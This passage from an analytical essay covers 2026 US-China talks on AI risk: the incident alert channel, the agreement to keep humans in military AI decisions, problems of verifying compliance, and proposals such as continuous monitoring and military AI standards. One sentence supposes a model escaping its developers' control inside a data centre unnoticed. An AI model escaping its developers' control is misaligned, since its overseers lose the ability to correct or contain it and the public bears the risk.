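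Their objection that a limit would end the United States' lead is harder to answer. A cap that stopped American companies and let Chinese ones catch up would be a concession even if inspections worked perfectly. To accept it, American leaders would have to believe that the danger of an unrestricted race outweighed the value of staying ahead.

### The agreements of September and November 2026

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during this round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

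During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to:

- hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November
- set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American and Chinese announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI". The countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

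Neither part of the AI agreement provides for verification. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments still had not said by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

An incident alert resembles a New START notification but is much harder to check. American satellites would detect a missile launch that Russia failed to announce. If a Chinese or American model escaped its developers' control inside a data centre, the other country might see nothing, so a government could fail to report it with little risk of being caught. A channel for such alerts also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American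 counterpart.

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but neither had promised to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their joint nuclear declaration with Putin. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but at another he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation.

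The understanding goes further than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it has no known verification either, and neither government has explained how it will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. Inspectors would find compliance very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

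The understanding is the main known result on AI from November. The dialogue's next round was still pending on 17 November, and neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December.

### Planning for a breakdown

Analysts disagree about what to do when a rival might stop admitting inspectors. One response is to rely less on visits. New START's notifications outlasted its inspections because they did not depend on travel. Continuous monitoring, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour, would not depend on travel either once the meters and network recorders were installed.

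Either country could still switch off the meters it hosts, just as Russia ended its notifications with a single decision. With continuous monitoring, the other side would at least notice the refusal within hours, rather than at the next scheduled visit.

China and the United States may conclude that responding quickly matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a large data centre could exceed a strict training limit in about a day, while adding hundreds of warheads to missiles takes months. The two countries would therefore need to agree in advance on how long a gap in the data could last and what would happen next. For example, a day without data might automatically lead to a visit, and a week without data might lead to a suspension of chip deliveries.

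Designers could go further and make chips stop working unless both governments kept renewing a licence. That would protect best against a breakdown, but it is almost exactly what China accused Nvidia of building.

### Technical cooperation before a treaty

Others would start with practical work and leave limits for later. Daley proposes that American and Chinese experts test monitoring systems together. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to talk regularly before they face an AI emergency. Nuclear negotiators had decades of such contact, and it helped them agree on details like the covers for reentry vehicles.

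Joint tests would suit the current politics fairly well because they would not create the global authority that Kratsios opposes, and China could examine the equipment before deciding whether to admit it. The talks on testing models before release could be a start, although testing a model for dangerous abilities is very different from proving to a rival that nobody trained a larger one.

Years of technical contact under New START did not stop Russia's leaders from cancelling the Cairo meeting. Joint technical work can make an agreement possible sooner if leaders want one, but it may do no more than that.

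Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A laboratory's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. If Shaw and colleagues are right, the companies should take part from the beginning, because they would host the inspectors and they make many of the decisions an agreement would need to influence.

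### Doing without verified limits

Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the bargaining model of inspections, and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI. In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so a quick inspection cannot establish compliance. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a closer inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

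They think this is why an IAEA for AI would fail. Nuclear facilities are a small, separate industry, and an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. They argue that inspectors verifying limits on an AI model would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner uses it.

Vaynman and Volpe would therefore try to keep military uses of AI recognisable rather than limit AI itself. Governments could require weapons to use separate hardware, isolated networks or verifiable software "watermarks". In their Cold War example, long-range missiles and space rockets had similar launch sites in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers were putting missiles in hardened underground silos and launching space rockets from above ground. These choices made the two easy to tell apart, although nobody made them to help arms control.

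An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to profitable markets or get help with compliance costs. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the leading states would benefit too, because visible weapons deter rivals better than secret ones and leave open the option of limiting some later.

The dead-zone argument is strongest against agreements on what a model may do. A limit on training might need less access than the argument assumes, because hashes and power meters are meant to check computation without revealing algorithms or data. If such methods worked against a determined government, AI training would move partly out of the dead zone. They do not yet, so Vaynman and Volpe may be right about any agreement the two countries could sign soon.

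Their own proposal has a similar weakness. A military could hide an AI weapon by leaving off the watermark and running the weapon on civilian hardware, and inspectors would then have to search civilian systems to find it. The standards would work best for large, visible weapons, whose owners often want rivals to know about them, and would do little about a secret training run.

In another chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one, because rivals are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows what AI can do. Miles Brundage replies in his chapter that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and he calls for baseline standards with verification. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open. That is unlikely without some way for each side to check what the other is building, because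 China is secretive about its chips and the United States is determined to protect its lead.
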